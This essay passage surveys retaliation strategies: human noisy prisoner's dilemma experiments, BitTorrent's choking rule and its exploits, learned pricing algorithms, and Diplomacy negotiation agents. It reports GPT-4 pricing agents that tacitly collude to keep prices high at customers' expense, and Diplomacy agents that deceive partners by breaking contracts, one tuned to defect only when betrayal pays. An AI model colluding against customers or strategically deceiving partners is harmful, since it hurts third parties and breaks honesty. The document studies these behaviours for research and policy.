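|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZD-GTFT-2 | 2.834 |
| 2 | k42r | 2.825 |
| 3 | Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.33 | 2.819 |
| 4 | Tit-for-tat | 2.812 |

ZD-GTFT-2 is a zero-determinant strategy, meaning that it forces a fixed linear relationship between the two players' scores. It is generous because it takes the larger share of the loss whenever play falls short of full cooperation. Generosity probably helps even when no move goes wrong because Axelrod's field contains programs that occasionally defect without provocation, and these defections can start the same feuds as accidental ones. But the top four are only 0.022 points apart, so their order shouldn't count for much.

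### How people respond to noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play a noisy prisoner's dilemma for money in a laboratory at Harvard. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Players got a new partner for each game. In the main sessions the computer reversed one intended move in eight. It reversed one in sixteen in one set of control sessions and none in another, both with the 8-point benefit.

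The computer told players when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. A player who defected by accident therefore knew it was an accident, but their partner did not.

The table gives the results for the 8-point benefit, from each session's last four games.

| | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperated again after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
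| Returned to cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Fudenberg and colleagues call the behaviour in the second row leniency and use the word forgiveness only for the third. Both involve cooperating with someone whose defection is still on record. People were much more lenient and forgiving when they knew that moves could go wrong, and many said in questionnaires that they had thought the first defection was an error. They don't seem to have been acting out of kindness, since players who gave more money to strangers in a separate task were no more lenient than the others.

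Players were also more forgiving when the benefit was larger. With one error in eight, players who had retaliated returned to cooperation 15% of the time when the benefit was 3 points and 32% when it was 8. The forgiveness rate in generous tit-for-tat also rises with the benefit. In a game of this form, its formula reduces to q = 1 − c/b, which is 1/3 for the smallest benefit and 3/4 for the largest.

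Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which rules people were using by comparing their moves with 20 candidate rules. With the 8-point benefit and one error in eight, about 20% played tit-for-two-tats and another 9% waited for three defections in a row before retaliating. Only 7% played tit-for-tat, 23% always defected, and nobody seems to have played win-stay, lose-shift. Most of the leniency came from people who waited for a second or third defection rather than forgiving at random, as generous tit-for-tat does. An agent would need to remember more than the last round to copy these lenient players.

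To find out what each rule was worth, they simulated it against the estimated mix of players. With the 8-point benefit and one error in eight, the expected points per game were:

| Rule | Points per game |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | 28.1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 25.4 |
| Grim trigger | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 21.0 |

Waiting for a second defection before retaliating earned only about 2% more than tit-for-tat. The big losses came from refusing to forgive, and a player who used grim trigger would have done worse than one who never retaliated. With a benefit of 3 points, by contrast, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and it earned the most, 3.7 points a game, compared with 2.4 for tit-for-tat and 1.5 for tit-for-two-tats. Leniency helped only where the gains from cooperation were large enough for most other people to cooperate.

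A lenient player might also do well to consider when a partner first defected, rather than overlook every first defection. Suppose that 23% of partners always defect, as in the sessions above, and that the rest always mean to cooperate. If a partner defects in the first round, the chance that it was an accident is 32%. That chance rises to 77% if the partner cooperated once before defecting, and to 96% if it cooperated twice.

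The main finding seems solid. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

Lenient rules could still be exploited. A partner can take advantage of tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round, as Tester did, so it is not an equilibrium at any of the four benefit levels. At the 8-point benefit, the best reply to the actual mix of players was to defect in the first round and then play tit-for-two-tats. Nobody did this, and it would have earned only 0.2% more than playing tit-for-two-tats from the start.

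Noise can even make a lenient rule harder to exploit. One version of grim trigger overlooks an isolated defection but defects forever after two consecutive rounds that each contain a defection. A partner can defect once without being punished if moves never go wrong, but errors make this risky because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that with the 8-point benefit this rule is an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3% and 28%, but not when it is zero.

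## BitTorrent: a retaliation rule in software used by millions

The people in that experiment chose when to retaliate. In BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files over the internet, retaliation is automatic, and most users don't change the software's settings.

File sharing is a social dilemma. Sending data takes up the sender's connection and helps only the receiver, so each user does best by downloading from others and sending nothing. But if everyone did this, nobody would get a file. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled 24 hours of traffic on Gnutella, a network which predates BitTorrent. They found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all responses. According to *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005), the network's performance later got worse.

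Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent so that downloaders trade with each other. The software cuts a file into pieces, typically a quarter of a megabyte each, and the computers downloading it ("peers") send each other the pieces they lack. A peer can temporarily refuse to send to another, which Cohen calls choking.

### The choking algorithm

Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes the rule that decides whom to refuse. Each peer's program does the following:

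1. It measures how fast each other peer is sending to it, averaged over roughly the last 20 seconds.
2. It sends to the few peers with the best rates, and refuses the rest. By default it serves four at a time.
3. It ranks the peers again every ten seconds and changes nothing in between, because a new transfer needs about that long to reach full speed.
4. It serves one peer whatever its rate, and passes this slot to another peer every 30 seconds. This is called optimistic unchoking.

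*The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008), the official standard, gives the same ten- and 30-second intervals but no length for the measuring window. It counts the optimistic slot as one of the four, which leaves three for the best senders, and makes new connections three times as likely as others to start in that slot. *choker* (pkg.go.dev, 2026), a small software package, still uses the ten-second ranking and single optimistic slot, while the libtorrent library adjusts the number of slots automatically.

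Suppose Nina's computer can upload 100 kilobytes a second and five peers want pieces from it. Her program splits this capacity equally among four of them.

| Peer | Sends to Nina (KB/s) | Gets from Nina (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 25 |
| D | 10 | 0 |
| E (new) | 0 | 25 (optimistic slot) |

Now B stops sending. Ten seconds later its average has fallen to 15, still higher than D's. After 20 seconds it is zero, so Nina's program chokes B and uploads to D instead. Nina loses nothing by retaliating, because the bandwidth goes to someone who is sending her data.

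If B starts sending at 30 again, its average is back to 15 after ten seconds and it regains its slot from D. The program ignores anything B did more than 20 seconds ago, so this is forgetting rather than forgiveness. Cohen chose the short window because earlier versions, which ranked peers by long-term totals, performed poorly. The value of a connection changes quickly as other peers come and go. With a short window, the program also doesn't need to determine whether B was cheating or had a bad connection. It treats both alike, which is tolerable when the penalty is small and easy to reverse.

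But B's program might not start sending again. If it follows the same rule, it has no reason to serve Nina while she is choking it, and the two could go on refusing each other, like two tit-for-tat players after a double defection. The optimistic slot ends the deadlock. If each program picks at random from 50 neighbours every 30 seconds, one of the two will try the other after about 12 minutes on average. B meanwhile gets trial slots from other peers.

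Newcomers need the optimistic slot even more, because they have nothing to trade. In 30 seconds E receives 750 KB from Nina, almost three pieces. Nina already has those pieces, so E has to trade them with other peers for pieces she lacks before it can upload to her. If E then sends her 25 KB/s for 20 seconds, it overtakes C.

Cohen added another rule to help a peer recover when its partners stop uploading to it. If a neighbour sends nothing for over a minute, the program stops uploading to that neighbour except through an optimistic slot. A peer that many others have cut off therefore often has several optimistic slots open at once, so it makes more unconditional offers than usual and its download recovers faster.

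The optimistic slot also lets free riders download. If everyone has about the same number of neighbours, a peer that never uploads still occupies one such slot on average. A program called BitThief relied on these slots, contacting as many peers as it could and uploading nothing. Seeds, the peers that already have the whole file, can't retaliate against it either, because they don't need anything from other peers.

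### BitTyrant: paying as little as possible

The choking algorithm isn't part of the protocol that peers must follow to communicate, so anyone can replace it in their own program. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007) replaced it to find out whether a selfish user could gain.

Nina's table shows the weakness they exploited. A sends 50 KB/s and gets 25, the same as C, which sends only 20. To stay among the top three, A only has to beat D, so it could cut its rate to 11 and still get 25. Piatek and colleagues estimated from measurements of real peers that a peer sending 100 KB/s to each partner could drop to 15 and lose only 1% of its chance of being served. Going from 15 to 10 would reduce that chance by about 40%.

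Their program, BitTyrant, searches for the lowest upload rate that will get each neighbour to reciprocate. It estimates how much it must send each neighbour and how much it will get back. It then serves the neighbours with the best return first, until its capacity runs out. Its adjustments are nearly the reverse of tit-for-tat, because it cuts what it sends a neighbour by 10% after three rounds of reciprocation and raises it by 20% if the neighbour fails to reciprocate.

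The researchers ran BitTyrant and an ordinary BitTorrent program at the same time in 114 live groups of downloaders ("swarms"), limiting each program's uploads to 128 KB/s. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter of downloads were at least twice as fast.

That is good evidence that the whole program worked, but not that trimming the rates was the reason, because BitTyrant also contacts many more peers than an ordinary program. In *Unveiling BitTyrant*, Carra, Neglia and Michiardi (2008) simulated it with at most 80 neighbours, and much of its advantage disappeared. Against a newer version of the standard program, it could lose the advantage completely. They attribute most of the gain to the extra connections.

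The two groups also disagree about what happens if everybody switches to BitTyrant. In an experiment on 350 machines, Piatek and colleagues found that downloads got faster on average as long as users still gave all their spare capacity. When fast peers withheld capacity that brought them nothing in return, slow peers' downloads took 733 seconds on average, up from 314. Carra and colleagues found a severe loss of efficiency. One reason for the difference is that Carra and colleagues left out BitTyrant's cooperative mode, in which BitTyrant programs detect each other and raise their rates together. They left it out because a program that kept cutting its rate would do better than one that cooperated. Without this mode, two BitTyrant peers that serve each other both keep reducing what they send.

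Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well mainly because most people used the software without modifying it and a minority of fast peers uploaded more than they had to.

### An auction instead of tit-for-tat

Levin, LaCurts and colleagues (2008), in *BitTorrent is an Auction*, argue that the rule is an auction and that researchers had been wrong to call it tit-for-tat. In a long game, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate every time, whereas the best reply to Nina's program is to bid just enough upload to come last among the winners, which is what BitTyrant tries to do. Nina's program compares a peer only with the other bidders, not with any standard of fair dealing. If E outbids C, C can lose its place without having done anything wrong, and A can cut its contribution by almost four-fifths without being punished.

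The auction view also predicts an attack that BitTyrant doesn't use. If A poses as two peers and sends 21 KB/s from each, both outbid C. A then sends 42 KB/s in total instead of 50, and gets 50 back instead of 25. A also gets extra optimistic slots through its fake identities.

The remedy that Levin and colleagues propose is to give each peer a share of the bandwidth in proportion to what it sent in the previous round:

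share of peer j = total upload × (amount j sent) / (amount all peers sent).

With the rates in the table, Nina's peers send her a total of 110 KB/s. A gets 100 × 50/110, or about 45, B gets 27, C gets 18 and D gets 9. If A cuts its rate to 11, it gets only about 15. If A instead splits into two peers that send 25 each, each gets about 23, so A gains nothing. Retaliation is now graded, and whenever a peer sends less, it gets less back.

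In practice, the proportional rule needed two additions. Peers that respond only to the previous round can end up sending in alternate rounds, as two tit-for-tat players do after an accidental defection, so the program, PropShare, uses a weighted average of the last four contributions. It also reserves 20% of its bandwidth for trying new neighbours, so E would still get something.

Levin and colleagues prove that splitting into several identities doesn't help a peer against this rule. The rule isn't quite an equilibrium, but in their simulations a peer that departed from it, with perfect information about the other peers, improved its speed by less than 1%. In tests on 21 live swarms, PropShare was much faster than the ordinary program in all but one. It was roughly as fast as BitTyrant, which was often the fastest.

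They then ran tests on about 110 machines. In each test, one peer used either of the two programs, and the others all used the same program as each other. The table shows the single peer's average download time in seconds.

| Single peer uses | Others use BitTyrant | Others use PropShare |
|---|---|---|
| BitTyrant | 86.9 | 109 |
| PropShare | 70.5 | 107 |

A single peer among BitTyrant users did better with PropShare, while for a peer among PropShare users neither client was clearly better. Yet a swarm that used only BitTyrant was faster than one that used only PropShare. Levin and colleagues attribute this to BitTyrant's cooperative mode, which nobody has shown to be safe from cheating. These small tests, with 5 MB files, show that the proportional rule slows downloads only slightly in such conditions. The evidence that it resists cheating comes from the proofs, since no experiment can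 try every possible cheat.

### What carries over to AI agents

Nina's program can measure what it receives to the byte, and it checks each piece against a fingerprint published with the file. Two AI agents that swap computing time or data could make similar checks. If they swap advice or promises of future help, they will often disagree about who delivered what, which leads to the perception errors described in the previous section. Even in BitTorrent, a peer has to rely on its neighbours' reports of which pieces they have. Levin and colleagues found that a peer could stay in demand for longer by hiding some of its pieces, and that when every peer did so, downloads took 12% longer on average.

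Refusal also does little harm in BitTorrent, because a choked peer has dozens of other sources and the connection stays open. An agent that can replace a partner within seconds can copy the rule almost unchanged, but a bakery with only one possible yeast supplier may stop its own ovens if it cuts that supplier off.

The harder problem is that someone who runs an AI agent can often escape its bad record by opening a new account for it. This helps more when other agents remember offences for longer. The standard BitTorrent rule gives peers little reason to change identity, because their records last only 20 seconds. Azureus, the most popular BitTorrent program in the measurements by Piatek and colleagues, kept longer records and gave fewer optimistic slots to peers that had taken more than they gave. A cheat could get round that by reconnecting under a new identifier.

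*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyses this problem in a large population whose members play the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Everyone cooperates if players can't change their names, because the others can punish a cheat the next time they meet it. But a cheat that can change its name freely returns as a newcomer. The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while their established partners defect.

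With the payoffs used here, this is the one-week penance from the opening section, with the same threshold of 2/3 for δ. The difference is that every stranger must serve it, because nobody can tell which ones are returning cheats. When the newcomer is honest, the pair still earns 5 in that round instead of 6. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than this one in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

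BitTorrent favours new connections. This carries little risk because trying out a new peer uses one upload slot for 30 seconds, but an agent that gives strangers credit or access to private files risks far more. Levin and colleagues suggest making newcomers upload in return for their first pieces. An established peer sends the newcomer an encrypted piece, the newcomer forwards it to another peer, and the established peer sends the newcomer the key only after the other peer confirms that the piece arrived. The newcomer has then uploaded as much as it has downloaded.

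Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. One is an entry fee, which makes each new name expensive but also shuts out honest players who expect to earn little. The other is a certificate that gives each person a single identifier in a given marketplace without revealing who they are. For AI agents, the issuer would have to limit certificates by owner. Otherwise, an owner could get one for every copy of an agent and replace a copy that has a bad reputation with a new one.

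## Pricing algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

Bram Cohen wrote BitTorrent's retaliation rule, but some pricing programs have learned a similar rule by trying out prices and tracking their profits. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two such programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices high. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too.

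### Learning prices by trial and error

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of learning from rewards. Each one keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. The number in a cell, Q, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next row).

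The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far one result can move the estimate. The discount factor δ is 0.95. If a cell holds 600, the period's profit is 32 and the highest Q in the next row is 640, the cell becomes 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32 + 0.95 × 640) = 606. Early on, the program picks nearly all its prices at random. Over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest Q in its row.

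The two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make (the dollars are only for illustration). Each program chooses among 15 prices between $1.43 and $1.97 based only on the two firms' prices from the previous period, so its table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows. It starts with no information about demand and can't send messages to its rival.

If the firms met only once, each would charge about $1.47, the price at which neither gains by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.93. Calvano and colleagues measure where the programs end up between these two outcomes:

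Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In 1,000 runs of the main experiment, Δ averaged 0.85. It stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

### The forced price cut

The programs might charge high prices because they are cooperating, or because they haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, and then let it follow its own table again.

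The table below shows a typical case, in which both programs had settled on $1.78. The prices come from the researchers' reported averages. The profits follow from their demand formula, assuming 100 potential customers.

| Period | Forced program's price | Rival's price | Forced program's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.78 | $1.78 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| 1 | $1.58 (forced) | $1.78 | 35.5 | 21.4 |
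| 2 | $1.55 | $1.55 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| 3 onwards | rising | rising | rising | rising |
| After 5–7 periods | $1.78 | $1.78 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

The program forced to cut its price gains 3.2 in period 1 and loses 6.9 in period 2, so one period of retaliation outweighs the gain. Over the whole episode, the cut typically lowers the program's discounted profit by 3 to 4%. Such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

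The rival could have punished harder, since $1.55 is still above the competitive price. It also stops punishing. Grim trigger never appeared in these experiments. Calvano and colleagues think this is because both programs keep trying random prices during training, so a program that never resumed cooperation would soon be stuck in a price war. Random exploration thus has the same effect as the accidental defections discussed earlier.

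Nobody programmed this pattern, which looks like retaliation followed by a return to high prices that is closer to forgetting than to forgiveness. By period 3, neither program has any record of who cut first. Each program's input is the two low prices from the previous period, and it has learned to respond to them by raising its price.

The length of the punishment varies with the market. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learning program learned to punish a price cut for exactly one period. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), where demand fluctuated, prices stayed low for much longer after a cut and then jumped back up.

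### What the customers lose

The two sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperate" means charging the high price. The next table uses the same demand formula and adds the customers, who are not players in the game. Their figure is their surplus, which is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Seller B charges $1.78 | Seller B charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A charges $1.78** | A 32.3, B 32.3, customers 44.0 | A 16.2, B 33.4, customers 61.4 |
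| **Seller A charges $1.47** | A 33.4, B 16.2, customers 61.4 | A 22.3, B 22.3, customers 71.5 |

When the two sellers cooperate, they gain 20.0 between them but their customers lose 27.5, so the total payoff for sellers and customers falls from 116.1 to 108.6. In the earlier example, cooperation between the bakery and the brewery raised the total payoff from 2 to 6.

The qualities Axelrod praised in tit-for-tat therefore work against customers here. Prompt retaliation discourages discounts, and a quick return to cooperation ends the price wars that benefit customers. Permanent mutual defection, the worst outcome for two tit-for-tat players, would give these customers the lowest prices in the table. Whether an agent should retaliate depends on what the retaliation protects and who it harms without giving them a say.

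### Whether the programs really learned to punish

Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding and punishing each other. Calvano and colleagues argue that their programs meet this standard. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish anything, earned little more than the competitive profit. So did short-sighted programs, for which a future price war hardly matters. With a discount factor δ of 0.35, the profit gain Δ was only 0.16. If the high prices came only from a failure to learn, they should have persisted in both cases.

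Other researchers have found high prices among algorithms that can't punish, such as simple learning algorithms that don't use past prices. The most thorough challenge is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and got the same response to a forced price cut. They then stopped the learning and tested what the finished programs would do in other situations.

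When researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival usually reacted much as it does to a price cut, dropping its own price to about $1.51 before both returned to normal. In 914 pairs, prices went back to the same place from all 225 possible starting points. The researchers conclude that the return after a price cut reveals little, because prices would have returned after any change.

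That doesn't rule out punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift also returns to cooperation from every starting point, and a rule can deter price cuts even if it reacts to price rises too.

The researchers also matched each program with grim trigger, a strategy that keeps its price high until its partner undercuts it, then retaliates permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it. This shows that most of them can't recognise a threat from an unfamiliar partner, though they may still punish price cuts themselves.

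Calculating how much a clever rival could gain gives much stronger evidence. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, in line with the original result. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso worked out the best long-run plan against each program, it raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs deter a single cut followed by a return to normal, but not a well-planned series of prices, much as tit-for-two-tats does not deter a player from defecting every other round. Neither program in a pair finds such a plan, because both have almost stopped experimenting by the time the other's behaviour settles.

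This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who report that in about half of their runs each program was playing a best response to the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only one-step changes, whereas theirs covers whole plans. When they trained five pairs until the programs' behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the gain shrank to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, and longer training might shrink the gain further.

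The programs seem to have learned a limited kind of deterrence, a response that makes an isolated price cut unprofitable. Whether economists call it that makes no difference to the high price customers pay, but it matters more for remedies. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, without further learning, average prices fell from about $1.78 to about $1.53. A new competitor could therefore disrupt the arrangement, at least until the programs adapt.

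### The objection about training time

At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence of widespread Q-learning among real pricing programs.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. They tested the second idea by giving trained programs new partners. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then climbed again as the programs adapted. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original training took, though at a somewhat lower profit.

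Newer algorithms learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used an algorithm that can set any price in a range instead of choosing from a short list. It can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same pace. Punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36% of the simulations. That is far below the 95% that Calvano and colleagues found, but still a serious risk if many pairs of sellers use such algorithms.

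### Language models as sellers

A seller can use a language model to set prices without training it on the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods, which would take 25 hours at one price every five minutes. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention retaliation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

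The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking of collusion.

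The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more, by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. But the agents wrote more than 88,000 sentences, so avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

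The retaliation was mild. With the instructions that led to higher prices, a 10-cent cut by one agent was followed on average by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period, and the effect then faded. The Q-learning program in the earlier example more than matched its rival's cut. Under the demand formula above, a one-period cut from $1.78 to $1.68 would gain a seller about 2.6, and the agents' smaller response would cost it only about 1. If these averages also hold for large cuts, the agents were avoiding price wars that their competitors would not have started. But Fish and colleagues estimated the response from the prices the agents happened to charge, and an agent might react more strongly to a sudden large cut.

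The original runs date from the winter of 2023–24, but Fish and colleagues report similar results with the newer GPT-5.2, and also when demand was noisy or the firms used different pricing algorithms. Such agents can also coordinate on things other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with a lasting memory divided up a market with several products without communicating directly.

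### What competition authorities say

Competition law has historically required some form of agreement or concerted practice between competitors, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* explains, and two programs that learn separately have made no agreement. Regulators have nevertheless begun to warn firms about such programs. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *AI and collusion*, a post by two of its officials (Croxson and Enser, 2026) on how AI and pricing algorithms "have the potential to facilitate collusion". The CMA warned that agents which firms adopt for efficiency could become a way to collude without an explicit agreement, according to *AI·알고리즘이 가격 결정 하면, 담합일까 아닐까* in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

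Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices*, a legal commentary on the post, reports that the CMA is also concerned about algorithms that react predictably to market events, because they make unspoken coordination easier. Axelrod considered it a strength of tit-for-tat that other players could predict what it would do. A separate CMA paper calls it "agentic collusion" when the agents of competing businesses interact in ways that weaken competition.

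Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who told an antitrust conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Their own work shows that a firm learns little by asking a model whether it will collude. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no, but agents running on an earlier version of the same model had set prices close to a monopolist's.

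France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Competing sellers may therefore often use the same model, as the agents in Fish and colleagues' main experiment did. In its summary, the authority says it is too early to predict how the sector will develop and recommends close monitoring.

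According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, the CMA is investigating the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott, which it suspects of sharing sensitive information through a pricing tool run by another company, CoStar. In a case of this more familiar kind, investigators can look for the data that passed between the firms, but there may be none to find if two programs have each learned to keep prices high.

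Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators instead test the programs in a simulation of the market in question, which nobody can do with a human sales manager. The findings of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso imply that forcing a price cut would not be enough. Investigators would also need to force a price rise and pair each program with an unfamiliar competitor, to find out whether it follows a rule for punishing price cuts or has only settled into a pattern with one competitor.

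## Diplomacy agents that punish broken agreements

The pricing programs couldn't send each other messages, so they never made agreements. Players of the board game Diplomacy spend much of their time making agreements, which the rules allow them to break. Researchers have used the game to test whether retaliation can make agents keep their agreements.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. The board has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), and a player wins by controlling a majority of the centres. In each round the players negotiate privately, then all submit their orders at the same time. Single units are equally strong, so a player often needs someone else's help to advance. If Red and Blue each send one unit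 to Paris, neither gets in, but Red takes Paris if Green's unit in Picardy supports Red's. Green may promise that support and then order something else, and Red won't find out until everyone's orders are revealed.

In some earlier work, agents could not break agreements. *Agent Madoff* (2019), for example, describes an agent built for a Diplomacy competition in which agents had to carry out every deal they accepted.

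At most one player can win a game of Diplomacy outright, so a deal that improves two players' chances worsens those of the other five. Two honest partners therefore gain at the expense of outsiders, as did the sellers who kept prices high. The win rates below measure how well a rule serves the player that uses it.

### Making contracts and breaking them

The main experiments come from the AI company DeepMind. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each agent could estimate every player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers then gave the agents two ways to make contracts, each covering only the next turn:

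- In a peace contract, neither side may move into a province that the other occupies or a supply centre that it owns, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both sides offer it.
- In a full-move contract, two agents fix the exact orders for all their units. Each agent can propose one such contract to every other player, then chooses one from those it has made or received. A contract takes effect only if both sides choose it.

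To judge a contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times with and without it. For full-move contracts, it looks for the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. Suppose one deal would add 5 percentage points to the proposer's chance of winning and 1 to its partner's, and another would add 3 and 2. The products are 5 and 6, so the agent proposes the second deal, which gains it less but gives its partner more reason to accept.

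Agents that negotiated in this way and always kept their contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. With peace contracts, the advantage was 56%.

The researchers then added "deviators", which could break contracts. The more sophisticated kind, the Conditional Deviator, negotiates exactly like an honest agent. Once it has a contract, it assumes its partner will comply and compares the best move the contract allows with the best move overall. It breaks the contract if doing so gives it a better chance of winning. These deviators won two or three times as often as the honest negotiators, who kept signing contracts with them throughout the game.

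### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tried two kinds of defensive agent. Both keep their own contracts and compare each partner's orders with what it agreed to. If a partner breaks a contract with them, they treat it differently for the rest of the game. Neither reacts to contracts broken with other players.

The milder kind, the Binary Negotiator, stops making proposals to a player who breaks a contract and declines all proposals from that player. It still chooses whichever move gives it the best chance of winning.

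A Sanctioning Agent changes what it is trying to achieve. From then on it picks the move with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α × contract-breaker's chance of winning.

The researchers set α to 1, so the agent will give up one point of its own chance to take more than one point from the contract-breaker. Suppose it has two possible moves:

| Victim's move | Victim's chance | Contract-breaker's chance | Other five players' total | Sanctioning score |
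|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance elsewhere | 20% | 25% | 55% | −5 |
| Attack the contract-breaker | 18% | 15% | 67% | +3 |

A shunning agent advances elsewhere, while a Sanctioning Agent attacks the contract-breaker. This is costly punishment, because the Sanctioning Agent loses 2 points to make the contract-breaker lose 10. The other five players gain 12 points in total without doing anything, so each would rather leave the punishing to someone else, which is a common problem when groups punish.

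The researchers tested every mix, from one deviator among six opponents to six deviators and one opponent, and measured win rates over 10,000 games.

| Conditional Deviators play against | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest negotiators | Deviators win two or three times as often |
| Shunning agents | Deviators' advantage shrinks sharply or disappears; they can still come out ahead when shunning agents are few |
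| Sanctioning Agents | Deviators win much less often than Sanctioning Agents when the latter are in the majority |

Shunning is probably weaker because a player that breaks a contract with one shunning agent can still sign contracts with the other five players until it has betrayed them too.

### A deviator optimised against the punishers

The Conditional Deviator is an easy test of these defences because it breaks a contract for even a slight advantage and so makes enemies early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which they optimised to win against six Sanctioning Agents.

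The Learned Deviator keeps all its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it acts as a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested various pairs of thresholds, in more than 40,000 games each, to find those with which the agent won most often.

| | Peace contracts | Full-move contracts |
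|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Deviator's win rate in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Lead over Sanctioning Agents' win rate, all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

So the best way to exploit the Sanctioning Agents was to be honest almost all the time. If every game has a winner, a lead of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games instead of the 14.3% that an equal player would win, or two extra wins in a thousand games. Even that lead may be luck, because its margin of error over 40,000 games is nearly 3% either way.

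The 53% win rate doesn't show that breaking contracts wins games. The Learned Deviator breaks them only when it can gain a lot at little risk, and a player in that position might well have won anyway.

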